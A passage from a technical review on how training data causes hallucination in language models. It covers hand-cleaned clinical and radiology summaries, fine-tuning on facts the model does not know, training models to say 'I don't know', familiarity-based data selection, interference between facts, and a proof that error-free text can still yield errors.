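- When models gave a US senator the wrong university, the right one was usually in the text as well.
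- When models described a famous meeting between two people who never met, the text rarely mentioned both people in the same document.

False statements in the data are therefore a poor explanation for many of these errors. The developers of most of the models hadn't released their training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched a public collection instead. Finding a false statement there also doesn't show that it caused the error, and they leave causal tests to future work. In summaries by the better models, 83 of 100 hallucinated statements misrepresented the article and 17 added something to it, whereas networks trained on XSum mostly added information.

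Influence methods are meant to get closer to the causes of a model's output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but searched only a small part of the pretraining text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model, using compressed gradients that took up 87 terabytes.

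They found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model. BM25 was better than their own method at finding passages that contained the fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points with passages from their method and 0.8 with passages from BM25.

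Chang and colleagues then traced 1,592 of the model's wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the answer, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key listed "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from loose associations. When asked which language "Présent" is in, it answered English, and one influential passage was a web notice repeating that an entry was available only in English. Removing false statements from the training data wouldn't remove this notice, since it isn't false.

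Chang and colleagues couldn't confirm their results by removing passages and retraining, because pretraining is too expensive to repeat. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran this kind of test with small models, the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences containing just one of the names, unless that name was very common. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts tested, and the second failed to learn only 261 of these.

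For those 261 facts, they used the contrast of Ladhak and colleagues to look for the sentences responsible. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names. The rest may still have contributed, since a sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer. If a model's false answers depend on as wide a range of sentences as its true ones, removing the sentences that state a falsehood may often not stop the model from repeating it.

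Removing whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced a 160-million-parameter model's toxic output to its training documents. Dropping the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, in models of up to a billion parameters. The same approach may work less well for hallucination, because a false claim is harder to locate in a document than toxic wording.

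## Patient summaries: fine-tuning on a small hand-cleaned set

A large language model can learn a new format from about a hundred examples, few enough for experts to clean by hand. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. Llama 2 averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after fine-tuning on 100 summaries written by doctors, and 1.55 after fine-tuning on cleaned versions of the same 100.

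### Why doctors' summaries go beyond the notes

The data come from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of anonymised notes from a hospital in Boston. The source text is the "brief hospital course", a section of about 550 words in which doctors describe the stay for other doctors. The reference summary is the plain-language text that the patient takes home, which averages 113 words.

The doctor who wrote that text knew more than the section contains. Some details come from other parts of the patient's record, some were never written down, and some reflect a change of plan just before discharge. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore note that the unsupported statements usually aren't the doctor's errors. The researchers used the short section as the source to save the annotators work, so they counted more unsupported statements than they would have found using the full record.

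### Labelling the unsupported statements

Under their protocol, an annotator marks the smallest group of words that makes a statement wrong, with one error per mark. Nine labels are for unsupported content, such as a condition, medication or date. Two more are for statements that contradict the notes or general medical knowledge. If a summary gives a pacemaker rate of 50, the annotator labels the number a contradiction when the notes give 40, and unsupported when they give no rate. Routine advice, such as taking medication as prescribed, doesn't count as an error, but "Your medication plan is attached" does if the notes mention no plan.

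Two sixth-year medical students separately labelled errors in 100 doctor-written summaries, then resolved disagreements by discussion. This took each of them 36 hours. They found 286 errors, the most common being unsupported wording that fitted no narrower label (76), conditions (52) and times (35). According to *Reverse Probing* (2026), which reuses these labels, the marked words make up 7.33% of the text.

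The two annotators often disagreed at first. Only 54% of the final errors were ones both had found before the discussion, and they had labelled about two thirds of those the same way. They later labelled 100 machine-written summaries from the experiment below and found 114 errors, 59% of which both had found independently.

### Training on the cleaned summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues then edited the 100 doctor-written summaries, much as the FaithDial workers edited dialogue. They replaced each marked error with a useful fact from the notes, or deleted the error if the notes had none. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 once on the original summaries and once on the cleaned ones. They prompted GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, with five original examples, five cleaned examples or none. Each version summarised the same 20 new cases, and the annotators labelled the results in shuffled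 order.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Key facts missing | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the training data cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% without making it leave out more key facts, although it left out nearly four per summary either way. The summaries became slightly harder to read, with 1.68 unexplained medical terms each instead of 1.05.

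The test covered only 20 cases, and the number of errors per summary varied widely. Llama 2's total fell from 52 errors to 31, or 1.05 fewer per summary. Treating the two sets of summaries as independent gives this difference a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could explain it. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that, because both versions summarized the same cases.

The annotators also rated summaries from 1 to 5 for quality. For this test, Hegselmann and colleagues used a third version of the training set, in which they had also corrected typing errors and other flaws. Summaries from Llama 2 trained on this version had a median rating of 4 for consistency with the notes. The doctors' summaries had a median of 3, as did those from LED, an older network trained on about 21,000 uncleaned examples. All three had medians of 4 for plain language, fluency and coherence,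 but about half of their summaries missed more than three key points. GPT-4 did better on every measure. These ratings don't show how cleaning affected quality, because the annotators didn't rate summaries from Llama 2 trained on the original data.

Word overlap with the doctors' summaries gave the opposite ranking. LED came first, and GPT-4 scored below Llama 2 on most measures. As on XSum, such scores partly reward unsupported content.

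### What caused the remaining errors

Cleaning mainly reduced unsupported conditions, which fell from 16 to 7, and unsupported medications, which fell from 9 to 1. Together these account for 17 of the 21 errors that disappeared. Unsupported wording (11 to 10), unsupported locations (4 to 5) and contradictions (3 to 4) hardly changed.

Some noise must have survived the cleaning, and the annotators' disagreements allow a rough estimate of how much. Of the 2.86 final errors per summary, one annotator had found 2.02 independently, the other 2.39, and both 1.55 (the match with Llama 2's error rate is a coincidence). If each annotator's chance of finding an error didn't depend on whether the other had found it, the true number per summary would be about

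$$\frac{2.02 \times 2.39}{1.55} \approx 3.1$$

The cleaned summaries would then still contain about 0.25 errors each. The true number may be higher, since both annotators would tend to miss subtle errors, but it would have to be about six times as high to match Llama 2's 1.55 errors per summary. Copying leftover noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of Llama 2's remaining errors.

Llama 2's limitations are a more likely cause. Given five uncleaned examples, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as Llama 2 did after training on 100 cleaned ones. Some errors also resemble standard medical advice, which Llama 2 could have picked up in pretraining. For example, in an invented case of pneumonia, both versions of Llama 2 wrongly told the patient to continue antibiotics at home. Hegselmann and colleagues didn't test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so their results don't show how often it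 hallucinated before training on the doctors' summaries.

### Radiology reports that mention earlier scans

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's previous ones and write that the heart is "unchanged" or that fluid has "decreased". A system that receives only the new image can't make these comparisons. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports for 18 keywords that suggest a comparison. At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports. The share that actually make a comparison is lower, since "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes".

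They rewrote 103 reports by hand to remove the comparisons, and used most of them to develop two automatic methods. In one, a classifier picked out sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a smaller network labelled each word "keep" or "remove". The second method matched the manual rewrites more closely (F1 of 0.84 against 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and cost less, so they ran it on the whole collection, which cut the number of keywords by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

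Deleting words left some sentences incomplete, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." It can also remove information about the patient's current condition. For example, "Heart size is stable" would have to be replaced with a new description of the heart, which only someone looking at the image can supply.

Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a system that builds its reports by choosing whole reports or sentences from the training collection, so any mention of an earlier scan is copied from a training report. Its reports became slightly more similar to expert-edited test reports on every measure. The score on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. Some of that gain is automatic, because the experts had removed comparisons from the test reports too. Ramesh and colleagues write that the system made far fewer references to earlier scans, but they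 don't give a count.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reports a count of hallucinated references to earlier reports, for a network that writes its own text. After ordinary training, 43.0% of its reports contained such references. Deleting every training sentence with such a reference and training again reduced these hallucinations by 99.8%. The same keyword program chose the deletions and counted the results, so it would have missed references that were worded differently. Even so, cleaning nearly eliminated this one kind of hallucination, probably because the network had learned it almost entirely from the training reports. A score for correct diagnoses also fell by 4.0%. Deleting a whole sentence about fluid that has decreased also removes the fact that there is fluid.

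### Cleaning larger clinical datasets

Hand-cleaning is too slow for large datasets. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) worked on the brief hospital course, which a system must write from all the earlier notes of a stay. They found with an automatic check that 59% of the reference sentences lacked support in those notes. They put wrong medical details into supported sentences and trained a network to restore the originals, using the notes as a guide. They then ran the network on the 595,300 unsupported sentences. One of these referred to cough medicine that the notes didn't mention. The network replaced it with a sentence saying that the patient arrived with a cough and on BiPAP, a form of breathing support.

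When a network was trained on the original references, 36.8% of the medical terms in its summaries had no support. Filtering out poorly supported references lowered this to 18.4%, and rewriting references lowered it to between 3.8% and 5.6%. Loss truncation (36.3%) and Filippova's noise tags (36.5%) barely helped. Rewriting also increased the share of supported facts that the summaries covered, while filtering reduced it slightly.

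A clinician who rated ten cases found less difference between filtering and rewriting than the automatic scores showed. Consistency with the notes rose from 1.5 out of 5 to 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with rewriting, but coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting. The automatic scores probably favour rewriting because the rewritten sentences were selected using a similar measure.

Hospitals now have another source of training data in the drafts that language models write and doctors correct. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 of these corrected notes from a commercial product and estimated that in more than 45% of them the doctor had added something the model could not have known. The estimate is rough because it combines an automatic count with a manual check of only 20 notes.

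Those notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues imitated the process with public records. Three small models drafted hospital-course summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what the doctor had written. It then listed the edits and judged whether the notes supported each one. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the edited drafts, with and without the unsupported edits. The table gives automatic scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

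| Training | Claims that the notes support | Doctor's details covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (prompt only) | 90.0% | 17.4% |
| All edits | 75.3% | 33.1% |
| Unsupported edits undone | 88.0% | 32.5% |

Undoing single edits keeps every training example, unlike the filtering in Filippova's experiment. The summaries also became steadily better supported as Jeong and colleagues undid more of the unsupported edits. Together, these results are strong evidence that the unsupported edits caused the extra hallucination. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten hospital stays largely agreed with the scores. They found the prompted model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all edits in eight cases. But the model trained on filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the prompted model's in nine.

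The edits are simulated, and GPT-5.5 both made and filtered them, although the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. GPT-5.5's judgements of support matched clinicians' in only 75–80% of the edits checked, so the filtered data still contained some noise.

### Models that are only prompted

Hegselmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 made 9 errors in 20 summaries with no examples in the prompt, 8 with five cleaned examples, and 14 with five original ones. These numbers are too small to be sure of a difference, but they suggest that cleaning the examples avoids the harm that noisy ones do and doesn't otherwise help.

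*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used the same task and labelling protocol with newer models. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in summaries by Llama 3.1 8B when it was only prompted, and 57 after it was fine-tuned on doctors' uncleaned summaries. Unsupported additions rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions went from 8 to 7. This fits the results for Llama 2, where cleaning reduced additions but not contradictions. The experiment included no fine-tuning on cleaned summaries, so it can't separate the effect of noise from other effects of fine-tuning.

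Seethakantha and colleagues got the lowest error count, 15, by correcting the model's own summaries instead of the doctors'. A program flagged medical terms that the notes didn't support, and the model revised its summary. They then trained the model to prefer the revised version to the first draft. Unsupported additions fell to 7, but 8 contradictions remained. GPT-5, with only a prompt, made 36 errors, so a newer and larger model doesn't necessarily make fewer. The counts aren't adjusted for length, and longer summaries have more room for errors.

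Qwen2.5-7B's prompted summaries were well supported but averaged only 109 words and covered about half as many of the doctor's details as its fine-tuned ones. Cleaning the training data therefore still matters for a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own records to get fuller summaries.

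## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The doctors' summaries contained true statements that the notes didn't support. A similar mismatch can arise when developers fine-tune a model to answer questions from memory, if some of the training answers are facts that it didn't learn in pretraining. The answers may all be correct, but the model has no way of working them out. Several researchers had suspected that such examples teach models to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with answers taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so false training data is unlikely to explain their results.

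### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues tested what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew before any fine-tuning. They counted it as knowing an answer if it could produce that answer when prompted. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples chosen at random, and recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They used these 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

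| Category | Most likely answer | Example | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and no sampled answer is | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

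They then built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share whose answers the model did not know from none to all. The test questions and answers shared no names with the training set, so the fine-tuned model could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had known the right one before fine-tuning, and used test accuracy as a proxy for how often this happened. Their definition therefore includes forgetting and excludes made-up answers to questions the model could never answer.

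### Slow learning, then damage

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. By then it had learned most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the training answers, and its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen.

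Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each dataset with the unknown questions taken out. When they stopped training at peak accuracy, removing these questions made almost no difference. After 50 passes over the data, the model trained without them was clearly better, and the gap grew with the share of unknown questions in the full dataset. The smaller dataset gave the better result even though it had no more known examples, so a shortage of known examples can't explain the damage.

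The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after training on 6,142 questions from a single category or from the natural mix.

| Training questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
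| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Training on unknown questions alone is an extreme case, and after 50 passes the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. With the natural mix, 50 passes lowered accuracy on these questions by only 2.5 points, and most developers would use far fewer passes.

A simple formula fits the results from all the mixtures fairly well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

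$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known answers that the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown answers that it has learned. Replacing a tenth of the training set with unknown questions, and training until the model has learned them, lowers the score by about 1.6 points. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, for seven kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

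Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known questions and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other highly known questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown answers. When trained only on known questions, the model ended at 95.8% accuracy.

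### Is a correct answer noise?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. The XSum summarisers may have learned something similar. Nothing in PaLM's parameters provides the answer "Hubbard County", just as nothing in the article provided Arteta's first name. Until the model has memorised the answer, it can only guess something of the right type.

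These training answers are true and have no source to contradict, so they are not noise in the usual sense. They don't match what the model learned before fine-tuning, and the same question may be harmless to a larger model that has already learned the answer. Nobody could find such examples by reading the dataset, and a perfect fact-checker would leave them all in. This is evidence that removing errors from the data is not enough to prevent hallucination.

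Treating the model's knowledge as the source is a useful but incomplete way to extend the noise account to these results. It would make "Hubbard County" a case of source–reference divergence. But a model's knowledge, unlike an article, changes during training, and most of the damage appeared only once the model had memorised the new answers. A habit of guessing also explains the summarisers' errors better than PaLM's, because the summarisers went wrong where they lacked information, while PaLM went wrong on questions that it used to answer correctly.

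### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied guessing more directly, by looking at what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer. They argue that a network can't easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but can still lower its loss by finding one distribution of answers that does reasonably well on all of them:

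$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With log loss, the best such "blind guess" gives each answer the frequency that it has among the unfamiliar examples, as in the weekday example. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution when it met an unfamiliar question in use.

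They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers A, B, C and D were equally common throughout. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the answers of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, while those of the model trained on the second approached an even split between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

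Kang and colleagues changed some of the training answers to trivia questions to "I don't know". A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had the answer "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. As a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random training questions, and that model used the phrase about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the training data has to pair the phrase with questions that the model can't answer.

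Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for declining to answer, a guess could never score lower than declining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to decline.

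Developers often use a separate model, called a reward model, to give these scores, and it can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that Llama 2 couldn't have verified. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on Llama 2's own biographies, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it learned to give such claims low scores. After Llama 2 was trained with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in its biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For summaries of book and film plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

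### Training models to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", in a training set where the model already knew half the facts. With the original answers and early stopping, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The replacements also prevented long training from lowering accuracy. After 50 passes over the training data, the model still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, while the model trained on the original answers had dropped to 38.8%.

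*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) kept the answer to each training question and added a statement of confidence. The model first answered each question once, and the researchers added "I am sure" if it was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They scored the fine-tuned models on average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from subjects seen in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On factual questions from unseen subjects, the method raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78.1 to 74.6. A higher score means that users can better tell which answers to trust, but a model could achieve it without making fewer errors.

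*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends the idea to longer answers by training models to write a helpful answer first and then state what they are uncertain about. The method had no statistically significant effect on how helpful or truthful the answers were, so its benefit comes from the statements of uncertainty.

### Choosing training data by what the model knows

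Another approach is to leave unfamiliar facts out of the training data. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first showed that more accurate training text can make a model less accurate. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved documents, and was then fine-tuned on each set separately. Before fine-tuning, 55.4% of its claims about 183 other people were correct when it could use documents and 39.1% when it couldn't. But after fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents, only 35.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those written without them.

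That difference is small for a sample of 183 people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced a much larger one. The score fell to 23.5% when the better answer in each pair came from the model with documents and the worse one from the model without them. It rose to 41.6% when both answers came from the model without documents and an automatic fact-checker picked the better one.

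Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, keeps the human answers to creative and other non-factual requests but replaces the answers to factual requests with the base model's own. With Llama 2 70B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. Errors fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers about as often as the ordinary model's. On a third test, of mixed factual questions, the share of correct claims didn't change.

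Becker and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, whose unchecked drafts made poor training data. Its size may be the reason, since a weaker model's drafts contain more false claims. They had better results with a filter that needs little compute, which keeps the human answers but drops claims that the base model gives a low probability. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 36.0% to 45.1%, and the number of supported claims hardly changed.

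*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a method that selects whole examples. The base model answers each instruction several times. An example counts as familiar if these answers agree with one another and many of them mean the same as the training answer. NOVA ranks the examples by familiarity and by quality, averages the two rankings, and keeps the top 5%. With Llama 3 8B and Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples of machine-written instructions and answers, NOVA raised the factual score for biographies from 42.4 to 50.3.

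However, three existing filters that ignore familiarity reached about 48 when they also kept 5% of the data. Much of NOVA's gain may therefore come from using fewer or better examples, and Si and colleagues don't report a run with a random 5%. Their other tests support a role for familiarity more clearly. On a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, selecting for familiarity alone gave a score of 55.6, compared with 43.7 for quality alone. But it also cut the score for following instructions from 64.6 to 48.6. The examples most familiar to a model seem too simple to teach it much else.

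Becker and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar claims by changing only the facts in the training answers. They estimated that Qwen3-4B already knew 79.4% of the factual claims in a set of crowd-written answers. From these they made three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and fine-tuned the model on each.

| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims, people and other subjects | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused, out of 500 |
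| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Only the fully known set helped, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. Part of the gain must come from the refusals, because a model that declines to answer about the most obscure people will do better on the rest. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet they differed greatly in how often they refused. Kang and colleagues' control suggests that the difference came from the answers in the training data. The fully known set contained answers only where the model had the knowledge, so refusals coincided with ignorance. The other two sets also contained confident answers full of claims that the model didn't know.

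Recall Rewrite, the strictest of Becker and colleagues' methods, had a related drawback. In a test with invented concepts, the model refused to answer 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 43.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%.

### Guessing or forgetting?

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that guessing explains the errors on known questions. They propose that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. To test this, they invented places and taught Qwen 2.5 which country each was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, training on either kind of name should do the same harm.

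The model learned every invented fact, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after fine-tuning on a million realistic names and by at most 4 after fine-tuning on the same number of identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for realistic names, 2.1 for identifiers, and 3.8 and 7.2 for two types of name that mixed them. The loss was greater the more a type of name resembled real cities in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning.

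A simplified model of memory shows why resemblance would matter. If the network stores each name as a vector $k$, then learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, roughly in proportion to

$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the brackets measure how far the two vectors overlap. One such change is tiny, but thousands can add up until a wrong country overtakes Italy. An identifier's vector overlaps less with Milan's, so it does less damage.

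This is good evidence against a general habit of guessing, but a narrower habit could produce a similar pattern. A model might learn to guess only for names that resemble those in training, much as the translation networks seemed to hallucinate on only one kind of text. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors spread to other tasks depending on similarity in wording rather than meaning, which fits either account. It also reports that learning new facts reduced the model's attention to the key names in a question.

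Both accounts could be right about different errors. Kang et al. measured what models write when they lack the answer, and the training answers clearly shaped those guesses. Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. measured the loss of answers that models used to have, which interference explains better.

### Teaching new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the damage, it should be possible to teach a model new facts while protecting the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues managed this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known questions for one pass, froze a copy, and then trained on known and unknown questions together with an extra penalty:

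$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})$$

The second term grows as the model's predictions on the training text move away from the frozen copy's. Accuracy on known questions now fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before (the gap was under 1.5 points). Penalizing changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well, leaving accuracy on known questions between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. The outcome seems to depend on whether training on the new facts also shifts the model's other predictions.

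When a developer doesn't need to teach the model new facts, it is simpler to update only the attention layers, which move information between words. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and kept 93.1% accuracy on known ones.

Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a realistic dataset where most of the facts are incidental. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a much smaller drop than in the experiments where half the facts were unknown. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 85.2% and attention-only training raised it to 86.0%. A judge model rated self-distillation slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at following instructions, and attention-only training slightly worse.

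The order of training matters too. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes teaching a model invented facts in a separate stage before the task that uses them, so the model already knows the facts when it learns to write answers. For long answers, this did better than every method trained on real data, while the same invented data without the first stage gave the worst results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduced the errors.

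Mixing known facts into the training data does not always keep fine-tuning from making a model less reliable. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) trained a small set of added parameters and found that models learned the most new facts when the data also included facts they already knew well. But the models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and became less able to express uncertainty. Self-distillation may have the same weakness, since Kaplan and colleagues tested it on facts the model already knew, which doesn't show whether the model will guess when it can't answer a question.

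## Errors that arise from error-free training text

The models in the fine-tuning experiments had already learned from ordinary web text, which contains mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a model trained on text with no false statements will produce some if it meets a statistical condition that ordinary pretraining tends to bring about. The proof extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Together, the two papers make the strongest theoretical case against the claim that cleaning the data is enough to prevent hallucination.

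Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their standard example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls.

### From judging statements to making them

The proof compares writing a response with judging whether a response is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only valid responses must in effect be able to tell them from errors. A model that judges badly should therefore also write errors.

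For each prompt $c$, the plausible responses divide into a set $\mathcal{V}_c$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}_c$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a distribution $p(r\mid c)$ that gives every error a probability of zero, which is the assumption that all the text is true. The model's own distribution is $\hat p(r\mid c)$, and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that it responds with an error. The argument then runs as follows:

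1. Build a judging test. Half of its items are responses from the training distribution, labelled valid. The other half are errors picked at random, labelled invalid.
2. Use the model as the judge. Let $K$ be the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. The model accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above $1/K$, and rejects it otherwise. Its share of wrong verdicts is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid").
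3. Look at the errors that the model accepts. For a given prompt, each has a probability above $1/K$ of being the model's response but makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the judging test. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.
4. Look at the valid responses that the model rejects. Suppose they make up a fifth of the training text. If the model's probabilities are well matched to the text, about a fifth of its own output must also fall below the threshold. Little of that output can be valid, because each prompt has few valid responses and each of those below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/K$. The rest must be errors.

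Adding the two parts gives the theorem:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

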